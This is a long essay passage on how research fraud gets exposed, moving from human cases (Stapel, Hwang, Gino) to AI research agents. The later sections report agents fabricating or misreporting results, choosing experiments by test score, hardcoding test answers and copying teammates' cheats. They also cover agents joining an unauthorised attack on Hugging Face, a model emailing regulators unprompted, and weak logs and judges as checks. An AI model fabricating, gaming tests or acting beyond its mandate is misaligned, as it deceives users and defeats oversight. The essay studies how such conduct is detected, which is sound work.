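Padilla knew that an experiment in Goodwin's application had never taken place. No other whistleblower in the table had evidence this strong. Stapel's students believed he visited schools, and Dias's students knew only that they had not watched certain measurements, which he might have made alone. Some members of Hwang's group knew that both tubes in a pair held the same DNA, according to the Pittsburgh witness, but they did not report it. People with such direct knowledge may have helped produce the false data, which would give them a reason to keep quiet.

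An earlier copy of the data is excellent for proving fraud but much less useful for noticing it. The assistant in Groningen had the unaltered files but no reason to check them, whereas Perez used the original list of cell lines to see which ones the laboratory had dropped. Ryu and the three at Tilburg noticed fraud without an earlier copy. Pages of raw counts led O'Toole to suspicions that the appeals board rejected.

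Seeing many datasets from the same source helps rule out a single mistake. The three at Tilburg recalculated several of Stapel's experiments, Perez went back to older predictors, and the Wisconsin students obtained a second grant application. If honest mistakes are equally likely to help or hurt a hypothesis, the chance that ten in a row all help it is 1 in 1,024. Real mistakes help more often than they hurt, because researchers check disappointing results more carefully than welcome ones. Access to many datasets also may not be what made insiders decisive, since three pages were enough for Padilla in the Goodwin case, and some of Stapel's co-authors saw his data for years and suspected nothing.

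Questioning the suspect worked well in three cases, with Stapel, Goodwin and Potti each changing their explanation when junior researchers pressed them. The changes were more suspicious than the original oddities, because honest scientists should know how they did their own work. But Goodwin reassured Padilla for a while, and professors at Hwang's laboratory ignored Ryu's calls. A suspect may also have a good answer, as Imanishi-Kari apparently did about the mislabelled mouse.

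Both reports that brought quick action came from groups, one of three people at Tilburg and one of six in Wisconsin. Members of a group can catch each other's errors, and a dean cannot easily dismiss them as one student with a grudge. Perez and O'Toole each reported alone and had much more trouble. However, PhD students in Groningen shared their doubts about Stapel's data and nothing came of it, and several of Dias's students had doubts that never reached three inquiries. Good evidence also attracts allies, so a group may be larger partly because its case is stronger.

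None of the five explains every case. In each confirmed fraud, a junior person could compare a claim with something they knew about how the work was done. Ryu compared Hwang's eleven cell lines with the skills of the people still in the laboratory, and Padilla compared an application with his own experiments. An outsider who sees an odd result has to allow for a typing error, unusual skill or luck, while an insider can often rule some of these out. Such comparisons can also produce false suspicions when the insider's access is partial. O'Toole had only part of the records, which misled her about the mouse.

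Being personally close to a suspect does not give someone process access. Stapel's friendship with his students seems to have made them trust him for longer, but they learned nothing from it about how he collected data. Process access was not enough either, because the earlier Tilburg reporters also worked with his datasets and were unsuccessful.

### Zoé Ziani, who had no access to the laboratory

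Zoé Ziani was a doctoral student studying how people build professional networks. She was not in the research group of Francesca Gino, the Harvard Business School professor whose work she came to doubt. In 2014, Gino, Casciaro and Kouchaki published a paper claiming that networking for professional gain makes people feel physically dirty. In *A Post Mortem on the Gino Case*, Ziani writes that she found this implausible, but that her adviser insisted for more than a year that she build on the paper.

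At first Ziani suspected only p-hacking, which means trying many analyses and reporting the ones that work. She changed her mind partly because the paper's first study had an extremely low p-value, and p-hacking tends to produce borderline ones. If there is no real effect, someone who tries 20 independent analyses has a 64% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05, but only about a 0.2% chance of getting one below 0.0001.

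A very low p-value can also mean that the effect is real, so Ziani needed other reasons to suspect fabrication. The paper relied on the "Macbeth effect", a supposed link between moral and physical dirtiness that had repeatedly failed to replicate. She also noticed that many of Gino's other papers combined an unlikely mechanism with a large effect and a tiny p-value. Like the three at Tilburg, she looked for a pattern across many results, but she used published papers instead of data files.

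Ziani also repeated the first study with the original materials. A blog post of the same name, *A Post Mortem on the Gino Case* (2025), quotes her saying she failed to get the original result and found serious anomalies when she compared the two sets of data. The blog's author replies that a close look turns up errors in honest studies too. He is right, and this was the main limit on what Ziani could do from outside. She could show that the paper was unreliable and explain why she suspected fabrication, but she couldn't show that anyone had changed an answer.

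When Ziani told her adviser about her doubts in 2018, the adviser dismissed them and implied she was making very serious accusations. Ziani later put a critique of the paper in her thesis. According to the extracts in UCLA Faculty Association's *And yet more on the data manipulation affair* (2023), her three committee members never discussed its content and did not answer a long letter asking them to point out anything inaccurate or unfair. At the defence, external examiners objected that she could not criticise a study she had not replicated, though one person found the critique brave.

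Two committee members then refused to sign off on the thesis until Ziani removed every trace of the criticism. One compared academic research to conversation at a cocktail party, and told her she was storming in and shouting. Ziani was terrified she would not graduate, so she submitted what she calls a "censored" version. This is her account, which she describes as opinion. If it is accurate, a student can face heavy pressure even when the person she criticises has no power over her degree.

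### What the data files added

In 2021 Ziani and a collaborator took their suspicions to Data Colada, a blog by the behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson. The three write in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023) that they examined Gino's studies with a team of anonymous researchers and sent Harvard a report on four of them in autumn 2021. The 2014 paper Ziani had questioned was not covered, but one of the four studies came from a 2020 paper on networking with the same three authors as the 2014 paper.

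One of the four studies, from 2012, tested whether people cheat less if they sign an honesty pledge at the top of a form instead of the bottom. Its data were in a public Excel file, sorted by experimental group and then by participant number. Eight rows in the two groups were duplicated or out of order, and those eight on their own showed a huge effect in the predicted direction.

Excel also keeps a hidden list of the order in which it calculates formulas. Data Colada used this list to work out where the rows had been before. Participant 7's row, for example, was now in the group that signed at the bottom, but it seemed to have come from the control group, where it fit in numerical order between participants 3 and 10.

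In *Refutation of Data Colada Claims about the 2012 PNAS Paper*, Gino objects that Microsoft never designed the list for this purpose and that Excel can reorder it to calculate faster. This is a reasonable objection to relying on the list alone, but Harvard had better evidence, an earlier file from the research assistant who had helped with the study.

Harvard's forensic firm could match only 90 of the 101 published rows to the assistant's file. *Exhibits 3, 4, and 5* (2023), also by Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, reports that the 11 unmatched rows included all eight participant numbers that the bloggers had flagged from outside. The probability of this happening by chance is about one in a billion (165 ways to choose eight rows from those 11, out of about 202 billion ways to choose eight from 101). The firm also found changes without an apparent cause in 52% of the responses, far more than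 anyone could have seen from the published file.

The 2020 paper's weakness was instead a mismatch between participants' ratings of how dirty or ashamed networking made them feel and the words they wrote about it. Data Colada's *Forgetting The Words* points out that one person whose ratings showed no discomfort had written "Gross, phony, supercilious, unpleasant, disingenuous". The bloggers suspected that somebody had changed the ratings and forgotten to change the words. Harvard could compare the published ratings with the original survey file, and by Data Colada's count, the university's report identifies 104 altered rows.

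In a 2015 study, the main effect was highly significant in the published data but absent from the original survey files, where the p-values were above 0.86. An outsider with only the paper could not have known this. Ziani and Data Colada's work justified an investigation, and the original files then showed that the published data differed from participants' answers.

### Who changed the data, and the dispute in court

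A difference between two files does not show who caused it. For the 2012 study, Harvard relied mainly on timing to answer that question. *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) summarises an expert report that Harvard filed in court. The assistant emailed the finished data on a Friday in July 2010, and Gino saved the file on Saturday evening. Less than 22 hours later, she sent her co-authors results from a version with many changed values and 101 participants instead of 98. Nine days after that, the assistant happened to send the unchanged data again.

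The assistant's copy, like the one in Groningen, was valuable because the person under suspicion did not control it. Simonsohn is not a neutral reporter, since Gino had sued him, his two colleagues and Harvard. However, a Harvard hearing committee reached a similar conclusion. According to Poets&Quants (2025), it found that nearly all the differences between two versions of the data strengthened the study's conclusion, and that it was implausible that anyone but Gino had been working with one of those versions. The original paper forms no longer exist.

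Gino writes on her website, "I did not commit academic fraud." Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025 and filed a counterclaim for defamation. According to a later Poets&Quants article (2025), Harvard accuses her of submitting a false dataset, last saved in September 2023 but backdated to July 2010, to make it look as if the assistant had sent her altered data. Gino has sworn that the file is genuine and that she found it among materials from her old office.

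On 2 November 2026, federal judge Myong Joun ruled for Harvard on all eight of Gino's claims without a trial. Chavez (2026), in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*, reports that Joun found "a substantial contemporaneous evidentiary basis" for Harvard's decision. Joun stressed that he was not deciding whether Gino had committed misconduct.

Later that month Gino asked him to reconsider her claim that Harvard had broken its contract with her. She argues that three of the four papers were too old under Harvard's six-year limit, and that the finding on the fourth relied on a timeline that Harvard's own expert disputed (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). The age limit is relevant to whether Harvard treated her fairly, but not to whether somebody changed the data. At the end of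 November the court had not issued a final judgment, and Harvard's counterclaim and its request for sanctions over allegedly destroyed evidence were still pending.

### The cases that nobody hears about

Known frauds are mostly those in which someone spoke up and others eventually listened, so it is risky to conclude that whatever these cases share is what exposes fraud.

Suppose there are 100 frauds, and in 50 of them the witness has peers who can confirm the suspicion. If officials listen to 40% of the witnesses with peers and 10% of those without, 25 frauds become known, 20 of them through witnesses with peers. The result is the same if 80 of the witnesses have peers and officials listen to 25% of all witnesses. The known cases therefore can't show whether having peers makes officials four times as likely to listen or makes no difference.

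Failed warnings in a known case are more informative, because the fraud is the same and only the report differs. The two Tilburg groups are the best example. But even these failures are known only because the fraud later came out in another way. Perez's memo became public through a lawsuit by patients, and without the lawsuit, Duke's statement that nobody had come forward early might have gone unchallenged.

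False alarms are even harder to count. A student who asks about a strange number and gets a good explanation usually leaves no record, so no one can tell from these cases how often an evasive answer or an improbable result turns out to be innocent. The O'Toole case is one of the few detailed records of a suspicion that did not hold up, and it survives largely because Congress took an interest.

Checks that don't depend on a whistleblower give some idea of what whistleblower cases miss. John Carlisle found signs of false data in many trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* by examining spreadsheets. Ziani's suspicions about the paper could easily have stayed unknown too, because her university accepted a thesis without the critique and she could have stopped there.

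## What logs, reruns and reviewing models can see of an AI agent's research

Research agents, the AI systems that plan and run research tasks, may have no student or technician watching them, but the computers they work on can store every command they ran, every file they changed and every output they received. An outsider could read this record, called the execution log, and learn much of what Padilla or the assistant in Groningen knew, without anyone having to risk a career to provide it.

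### From a task to a paper

In an agent pipeline, one or more agents take a project from a question to a written result. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) built a simple pipeline and tested it on topics from machine-learning workshops. One language model proposes an idea, another searches the literature, and the first writes a research plan. A coding agent then writes and runs the experiments, and a language model uses the coding agent's report, figures and log to write the paper.

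An agent can invent results during the experiments, for instance by making up numbers when its code crashes. It can also misreport its work when writing the paper, such as by describing its whole plan as if it had carried all of it out. The pipeline may also choose which of several experiments to develop and report, and a reader of the paper sees only the one selected.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose experiments by their test scores. They gave each system sets of five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst, then reversed the results on the test data, which researchers should use only for a final check, and left the other results unchanged. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 never picked the candidate that did worst in training. Afterward,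 when that candidate had the best test result, the system picked it 49% of the time. Choosing by test score makes a method look better than it is, because some of the winner's score is luck.

### Work that agents reported but had not done

Chen and colleagues found that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases, typically after their code had failed to run. The researchers tested the experimental stage on only ten tasks, with a model from early 2025, so the figure is imprecise and newer agents may do better.

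*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a clear fabrication by a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The agent's report compared two texts on heredity and environment. As an extra check, the agent claimed to have catalogued 30 statements about environment in one text and 14 about heredity in the other. The code contained no such catalogue, only 10 and 11 features that the agent had scored itself. The agent also claimed to have coded both texts in full, although its downloads had been cut short. A language model that graded the report without checking it against the code gave it full marks.

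Luo and colleagues had an advantage like Padilla's. They had made the data themselves, so they could spot some false results. They secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, which meant a valid method could score at most about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. It had used only part of the data or created an easier dataset, and its papers did not always mention this.

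For the largest test, *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, for 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, and had nine agents attempt each one. Of the agents' 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check. In 68, the agent claimed to have done work it had not done, and in 85, some numbers contradicted the agent's own records.

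These figures come from a strict test, in which a paper failed if it missed a single criterion. The judge was a language model, GPT-6 Astra, which gave its best marks to papers by GPT-6 Astra. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had a competitor's model, Claude Opus 5.5, grade 30 of the papers again. Claude passed 12 of them, while the original judge had passed 6, but it also rated the papers by OpenAI's agents as the cleanest. The ranking therefore doesn't seem to be simple favouritism, though the number of failures depends on the judge.

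Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 211 reported results from these papers by hand and found 53 that the agents' files did not support. Only 6 of the 53 were missing from the files altogether, and an agent might have calculated those without saving them. The other 47 matched numbers in the files that recorded something else. One agent reported a result of the old method as a result of its new one. Another gave 1.57 as a measure of computing overhead, but the matching 1.57 in its files was a time in seconds.

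Unlike Stapel, most of these agents had run experiments and then described them wrongly. As a result, the most obvious automatic check, searching the agent's files for each number in the paper, accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

### What an execution log can replace

Anyone who reads a complete log can know, as Padilla did, that an experiment never took place, because the log contains no command that started it. If the log also records each output as it appeared, it can serve the same purpose as the assistant's unaltered files in Groningen.

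Discrepancies between a log and the paper go unnoticed unless somebody compares the two. That person also needs to know what the agent was supposed to do, since a log records only what it did.

In one project that Lee and colleagues examined, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of mathematical function at two settings. The script that launched the experiments included them at only one setting. The agent then checked for completeness against the same script, so the check showed "41/41" runs finished while four planned runs were missing. Someone reading the list of commands would have found 41 successful runs and nothing odd unless they compared the list with the original plan.

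### Five seeds in the paper, two in the log

Suppose an agent's paper reports that a new method classifies images with 84.0% accuracy, averaged over five random seeds, compared with 82.5% for the old method. A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, so repeating an experiment with different seeds shows how much the result depends on luck. The log contains only two training runs, with accuracies of 83.6% and 84.4%.

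Only the log shows that three of the original runs are missing. The average is right, and a search of the files may well find 84.0 in a summary. The code may loop over five seeds, as the paper describes, and rerunning it today would give five results that might also average about 84%.

The missing runs matter because luck is much harder to rule out with two results than with five. If five runs varied as much as these two did, the 95% confidence interval would be 84.0% plus or minus 0.7 percentage points, which excludes the old method's 82.5%. With only two runs, it is plus or minus 5.1 points, so the new method might be no better.

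We still can't tell from the log why the runs are missing. The agent may have stopped early and written the paper from its plan, or it may have run the other three on a second machine that wasn't logged. A checker should look for the three result files and check the computing time. If each run takes two hours and the agent had one processor for five hours, it can't have finished five runs one after another.

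Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe similar real cases. One paper reports ten seeds when the agent ran nine, and agents reported some single-seed results as averages over three seeds.

### Code and reruns

An agent's code shows what it could have run, and a rerun shows whether the code produces the reported number. Checking both is a good way to catch invented results. Nobody could rerun DeepSeek's catalogue of 30 and 14 statements, which had no code. But a rerun produces new data, so it can't replace an earlier copy of the data, and in the five-seeds example it would make the paper look more honest than it was. Repeating Imanishi-Kari's experiments would have had the same limit.

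Reruns are not yet a normal part of judging agents' papers. *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, notes that people evaluate autonomous research systems by reviewing the manuscripts, without checking whether the results hold. Agents could do the reruns, but *RECLAIM* also notes that they have stopped early in this kind of work, so a reviewing agent that fails to reproduce a result may have stopped too soon.

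Investigators can also rerun the agent itself, which they could not do with Stapel or Potti. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) uses such reruns to estimate how much an agent's choice among analyses inflated its evidence, and corrects the p-value accordingly.

In one log from that study, Claude wrote that it had not led with its most striking result because "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". The decision was sensible, but someone who saw only the final result would not know about the other looks. With 30 independent looks and no real effect, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 79%. The paper cautions that Claude may not generally resist such selection, because agents' behaviour varied with model and context.

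### The chain of thought

The chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes while working out what to do. It may reveal why an agent did something, which junior lab members could rarely find out about the people they reported. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes this text as an especially important part of a log, because an agent's intentions often appear there before it acts on them.

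An agent's transcript can help separate carelessness from deliberate selection. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a 2026 evaluation by Owen in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this only in passing or not at all, but their transcripts showed that they were aware of it.

Still, the chain of thought is weaker evidence than a list of commands. It can't prove that a run took place, since a model may write that it has finished five seeds when it has finished two. It may also omit the real reason for a decision. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models' stated reasoning did not necessarily match the process that produced their answers. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports lower chain-of-thought monitorability, which means the text is less useful for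 detecting what the model is doing. An agent's written plan to make up a number is strong evidence of fabrication, but the absence of such a plan proves little.

### Checking with the logs and without them

Luo and colleagues measured how much logs and code help a checker. They collected 200 agent projects for each of four faults. Half of each group contained the fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A Gemini model judged every project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

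| Fault | Correct with the paper alone | Correct with paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an unsuitable benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Letting test data leak into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Choosing a misleading measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the best results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Given only the paper, the model did about as well as chance. Adding the logs and code improved its performance a lot, but we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the logs, because the researchers did not test either without the other. They also planted some of the faults themselves, and when they put test data into the training set, they changed the log to match. This probably made the faults easier to find, since a real agent's log may contain no trace of what it did.

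Even with everything available, the model wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If 10 papers out of 100 had one of these faults, the model would catch about 8 but also flag 27 of the 90 sound ones, so more than three-quarters of its flags would be false. The flags could help somebody decide which papers to examine first, but they should not be used to decide whether an agent's work is sound.

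Reviewers who see only the paper can sometimes detect fabricated results. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) detects tables that an AI has made up by looking for mismatches between their text and their numbers, and reports a high detection rate with few false alarms. The claim in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) that current AI reviewers could not tell even if an agent had fabricated every ablation study (an experiment that removes part of a method to see whether it matters) is therefore a little too strong. But the *TAB-AUDIT* method would probably miss most of the errors that Alfaqeeh and his colleagues found, because real numbers from the wrong experiment look the same as real numbers from the right one.

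The type of checker also matters. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a simple program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the agent's result files. It accepted 7 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while Claude Opus 5.5, which was given the same evidence as the human checkers, accepted 19. But the program also failed to confirm 80 of the 158 properly supported numbers, so a number it can't confirm is a reason to look further but only weak evidence that anything is wrong.

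### What the authors of the research questions could see

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, with about six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and so knew the questions unusually well, rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

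The authors had spent months on the same questions, so they knew which alternatives the agents had left out. Viet Nguyen had worked on detecting when new data differ from the data a model was trained on. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal could work, which Nguyen called "a huge leap". He also recognised how closely the work followed earlier papers. A conference reviewer with only a few hours might have missed this.

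AI reviewers made many of the same criticisms. One objected that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not rule out a better one. But the AI reviews listed serious problems alongside minor ones, and the agents' own reviewer mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers the authors thought were clearly unacceptable. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. The authors' main advantage over the AI reviewers seems to have been knowing which problems mattered.

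Knowing a question well is not enough to tell whether a particular experiment took place, so Kirgis and colleagues read the raw records of the model's calls and all the code the agents had saved. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story. Both agents had dropped attractive claims when later tests went against them.

The records also contained five cases in which helper agents had made up or misrepresented results. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five, so none reached the final papers, and someone who read only those papers could not have known about them.

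Because the papers contained no known fabrication, the study doesn't show whether the authors would have noticed one. They might have found a false result implausible, much as Ryu doubted Hwang's success rate. The study also covered only two papers. The reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question.

### Who keeps the log, and who reads it

A log has to be complete, but agents often leave gaps. In the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate files or records, such as a dated plan or a training log for each seed, although the agents were told to include them. The log also has to cover any helpers the agent uses. A record of only the main agent's commands might have missed some of the five false reports that Kirgis and his colleagues found.

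The agent must also be unable to edit the log. In the same benchmark, agents submit their own logs with the paper and code. An agent that can write a false number in a paper can write the same number in a log, and the two will match. It is safer to have a separate program record each command as it runs and store the record where the agent can't change it. The assistant's file in Groningen was useful for the same reason.

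Finally, someone has to read the log, which can be very long. Kimi K3, one of the nine agents, typically took more than 4,000 recorded steps per paper. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 projects by hand and found that in 58 of them, the agent had been too lenient when checking its own work. Few laboratories or journals could read every project this closely.

The benchmark's automated judge took about 28 minutes per paper, while the agents took about 14 hours to produce each one. But the judge concentrated on a few headline numbers, and the 99 papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked with their program averaged 147 numerical claims each. The judge scored Claude Opus 5.5 about as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the program could confirm only 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers, compared with 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The researchers suspect that Claude Opus 5.5 got the headline numbers right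 and that many of its other numbers are hard to trace, but they would need to check more of its papers by hand to be sure.

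## Whether AI agents, or the people who run them, report fabricated work

Padilla went to his department head without being asked. A log can contain the same information, but it helps only if someone reads it. In an agent pipeline, the warning could come from an agent or from the engineers and researchers who run the pipeline. An agent could tell the user who gave it the task or the developer, the company that trained the model. It could also report to an outsider such as a regulator, but a mistaken report there would do far more harm.

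### Emails to regulators

In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card (a report on tests of a new model) for its Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model worked as an assistant in a simulated drug company and found that executives planned to hide 55 of 142 serious adverse events in a clinical trial. The simulated user had asked only a simple, loosely related question. Before the user could step in, the model emailed the Food and Drug Administration and the HHS inspector general about the fraud, copying the Securities and Exchange Commission and the news organisation ProPublica.

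The model's instructions had encouraged this by telling it to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even when that conflicted with routine procedures. Anthropic saw similar but somewhat less extreme actions with subtler instructions, and wrote that earlier models had done such things less readily. In 58 of 414 test conversations, Claude Opus 4 took a surprising high-impact action that nobody had directly asked for, compared with 36 to 45 for three other Claude models. Those actions include much more than whistleblowing, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model would report fraud.

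*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) tested whether several models would disclose staged misconduct to somebody outside the conversation. How often they did so varied widely between model families. Agents disclosed misconduct more often when told to act morally, and less often when the task was more complex or when they had more tools and a detailed workflow. Research agents typically have complex tasks, many tools and no instructions to act morally, so they would probably contact outsiders less often than Claude Opus 4 did in Anthropic's example.

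An agent can also refuse to take part in wrongdoing without reporting it. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a chief executive orders an agent to delete messages about fraud and about violence against an employee who planned to report it. The study classes refusing as neutral and only trying to get help as ideal. If an agent in a research pipeline refuses to invent data but doesn't report another agent that does, the invented data may still end up in the paper.

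### Telling the user

Most fabricated results don't call for an email to a regulator, and the user is the obvious person to tell. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (Guey, Jahangir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models tell their users about suspicious things they come across. Four models looked up facts, such as the status of a booking, on simulated web pages. Some pages contained a message asking a different AI to do something harmful, such as cancelling the booking and hiding the change.

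When the message was in plain English, the models mentioned it to the user in 36 of 128 sessions, 29 of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model said that the message was meant for another AI in only 16 sessions, all with Claude. The researchers then added one sentence to the task, asking the model to say if it encountered messages addressed to other AI agents, and the number of sessions in which the model said this rose to 127.

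Some of the agents that never mentioned the message had understood it. In its private notes, a Gemini agent described the message as a request for another AI to reveal a confidential filename and wrote that it would "not comply". It then gave the user the correct answer without mentioning the message. The researchers confirmed 11 such cases among the ordinary plain-English sessions.

Asking for reports may also cause false alarms. When the user had asked for reports but there was no message to find, the counting software still flagged 11 of 128 sessions, though it may have misread some. The request worked less well when the agent had to discover the problem. When the researchers disguised the harmful messages with a simple cipher, the models told the user about a message for another AI in 70 of 128 sessions. A filter that cut off many of the Claude sessions caused part of this drop.

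A researcher could easily add a similar sentence to a pipeline, asking each agent to report any result that another agent's files don't support, much as Kirgis and colleagues had their main agents double-check the helpers. But fabricated numbers look like any others, so detecting them may be more like detecting the cipher than the plain English.

### When a teammate admits to cheating

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested whether agents would tell their user about a colleague's false result. Each agent had to write a short program that passed five tests, but one test contradicted the instructions, so a program that followed the instructions would fail it. For example, a program to identify leap years had to count 1900, which was not a leap year. A teammate controlled by the researchers then posted in the team chat that it had "just hardcoded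 the expected value so all tests pass". It had written the expected answer directly into its program, much as a technician might record the time a mouse was supposed to take instead of the time it took.

About 30% of the 420 agents in these teams mentioned the cheating in their final report to the user. The published percentages imply that 108 of the 120 agents running the two Claude models did so, compared with 18 of the 300 running the other five models. Telling agents that a human auditor read the team chat made little difference (31% compared with 29%).

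Part of the gap arose because GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the teammate's message, so it had nothing to report. The other four models usually read it, but they mostly cheated too, whereas the Claude models never cheated. Some agents used the teammate's confession as an excuse, including one that told the user it had followed "the team's established practice". Kim Seon-jong was in a similar position to the agents that cheated, because he had helped make Hwang's false evidence.

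Even the Claude result is probably too optimistic as a guide to real research. The teammate confessed, so the agents did not have to notice a problem or work out what had happened, and they all had to write a final report to the user anyway.

Agents can also warn each other, but seeing a teammate cheat can lead them to cheat too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with similar faulty tests. Agents using one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, cheated 7% of the time when working alone, but 94% of them cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted.

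Warnings from honest agents often stopped other agents from cheating. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings to 2. Warnings were much less effective when the shared record labeled the cheat as accepted by the system. In that case, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label. If research agents behave the same way, a warning should come before other agents start building on a false result.

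Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test and did not copy the cheat in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a model that reports cheating in one setting may not do so in another.

### Did any agent alert a human in July 2026?

In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that no agent tried to alert a human, whether or not it had joined the attack.

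METR found only three to six agents that considered reporting. They seem to have decided against it because it was not their task, because they saw no easy way to reach anyone, or because they told the other agents instead. One agent that saw no way to reach anyone wrote, "We can notify? No user." None of the agents that gave this reason looked for another way. A different agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, but did not alert anyone.

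There were fewer bystanders than the totals suggest. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined, so at most about 50 did not. METR also used AI to search the agents' transcripts, a method it considers often unreliable, so it may have missed a case.

### Whether a model should report on its own initiative

Sometimes nobody else can report. In Anthropic's simulated drug company, silence would have left patients taking a drug without proper safety warnings. At Duke, an outside regulator might have stopped the trials sooner if it had seen Perez's memo. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that since using AI for auditing is reasonable, using it for whistleblowing is too. But it describes reports about other agents as perhaps the hardest case to argue, because it is unclear how much one agent learns about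 another's behaviour.

The main objection is that a model may misunderstand what it sees. Anthropic thought this kind of whistleblowing was perhaps appropriate in principle, but warned that it could misfire if an agent had incomplete or misleading information. O'Toole had incomplete information too, but she worked in the laboratory, while an agent may see only one folder for an hour. Somebody could also plant false documents in the folder to get a rival accused.

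Mistakes matter more because so many people use the same models. Suppose agents carry out a million research tasks, one in a thousand involves fraud, and the agents report 90% of the fraudulent tasks and 1% of the honest ones. They would then send 900 correct reports and 9,990 false ones. ORI could not examine them all, and the correct reports might get lost among the false ones.

Trust is another problem. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior* reported on the reaction to the system card. A lab head who fears that an assistant might email the government could keep it away from the raw data. Honest researchers might do this as well as dishonest ones, and the model would then have less information about how the data were made.

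These objections are strong against contacting regulators or the press, but much weaker against telling the user, who can often check a suspicious number in a few minutes. However, telling the user is pointless if the user is committing the fraud, as would have been the case if Stapel had used an agent. A university could deal with this by giving its agents the address of the research integrity officer, who, with enough time to read the reports, could discard mistaken ones before anyone faced a public accusation.

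Telling the developer is a less obvious solution. The developer could notice the same problem across many customers, but it knows little about any single experiment, and laboratories may not want it to read their files. In July, no agent told OpenAI, even though OpenAI was running the agents itself and so was in effect both developer and user.

### A witness with no career to lose

An agent is freer than a student to report cheating in that it doesn't need a reference, a degree or a visa. The Wisconsin students took about seven weeks to agree to report Goodwin, while the Claude agents that Ozer and colleagues tested usually mentioned their teammate's cheating in the same report as their own work.

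The agents in the July incident had no careers to lose either, but none of them told a human. An agent may stay silent because it was trained or instructed to finish the task and ignore everything else. If customers dislike a model that reports on them, its developer can train the next one not to, without telling anyone outside the company.

Adding more agents may also raise the chance of a report less than adding more people would. If each of five witnesses has a 30% chance of reporting and they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is 83%. Now suppose that three models in ten always report and the other seven never do. A single agent using a randomly chosen model still has a 30% chance of reporting, but if five agents all use that model, the chance that at least one reports is also 30%. The actual results are closer to the second case, since the Claude models reported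 about 90% of the time and the others about 6%.

The July agents were also similar to one another. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR then used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and found that it often uncritically adopted the view of the agent it was reading about. METR did not catch it lying, but could not rule out that it had.

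A better checker would be a model from a different developer, with its own access to the logs. It should also stay out of the agents' team chat, where it might pick up the habit it is supposed to report. Even then, models from different companies may miss some of the same problems, because they are trained on much of the same text.

### What the people running a pipeline see

The engineers and researchers who run a pipeline write the instructions, choose the models and receive the results. They can usually open the code and logs, which could let them see more of how the work was done than most co-authors can. But they may read only the final report. METR had three people at OpenAI for six days to examine about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They spent roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits on AI analysis and still could not check much of that analysis themselves.

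People in a laboratory often notice a problem without looking for one, as Ly did with Goodwin's application, but an engineer whose agent did two training runs instead of five will normally find out only by checking.

On the other hand, it is easy to report a false result if only the agent is to blame. The engineer doesn't have to accuse anybody or risk a bad reference. A number that an agent made up is not misconduct under the HHS definition unless a person acted at least recklessly.

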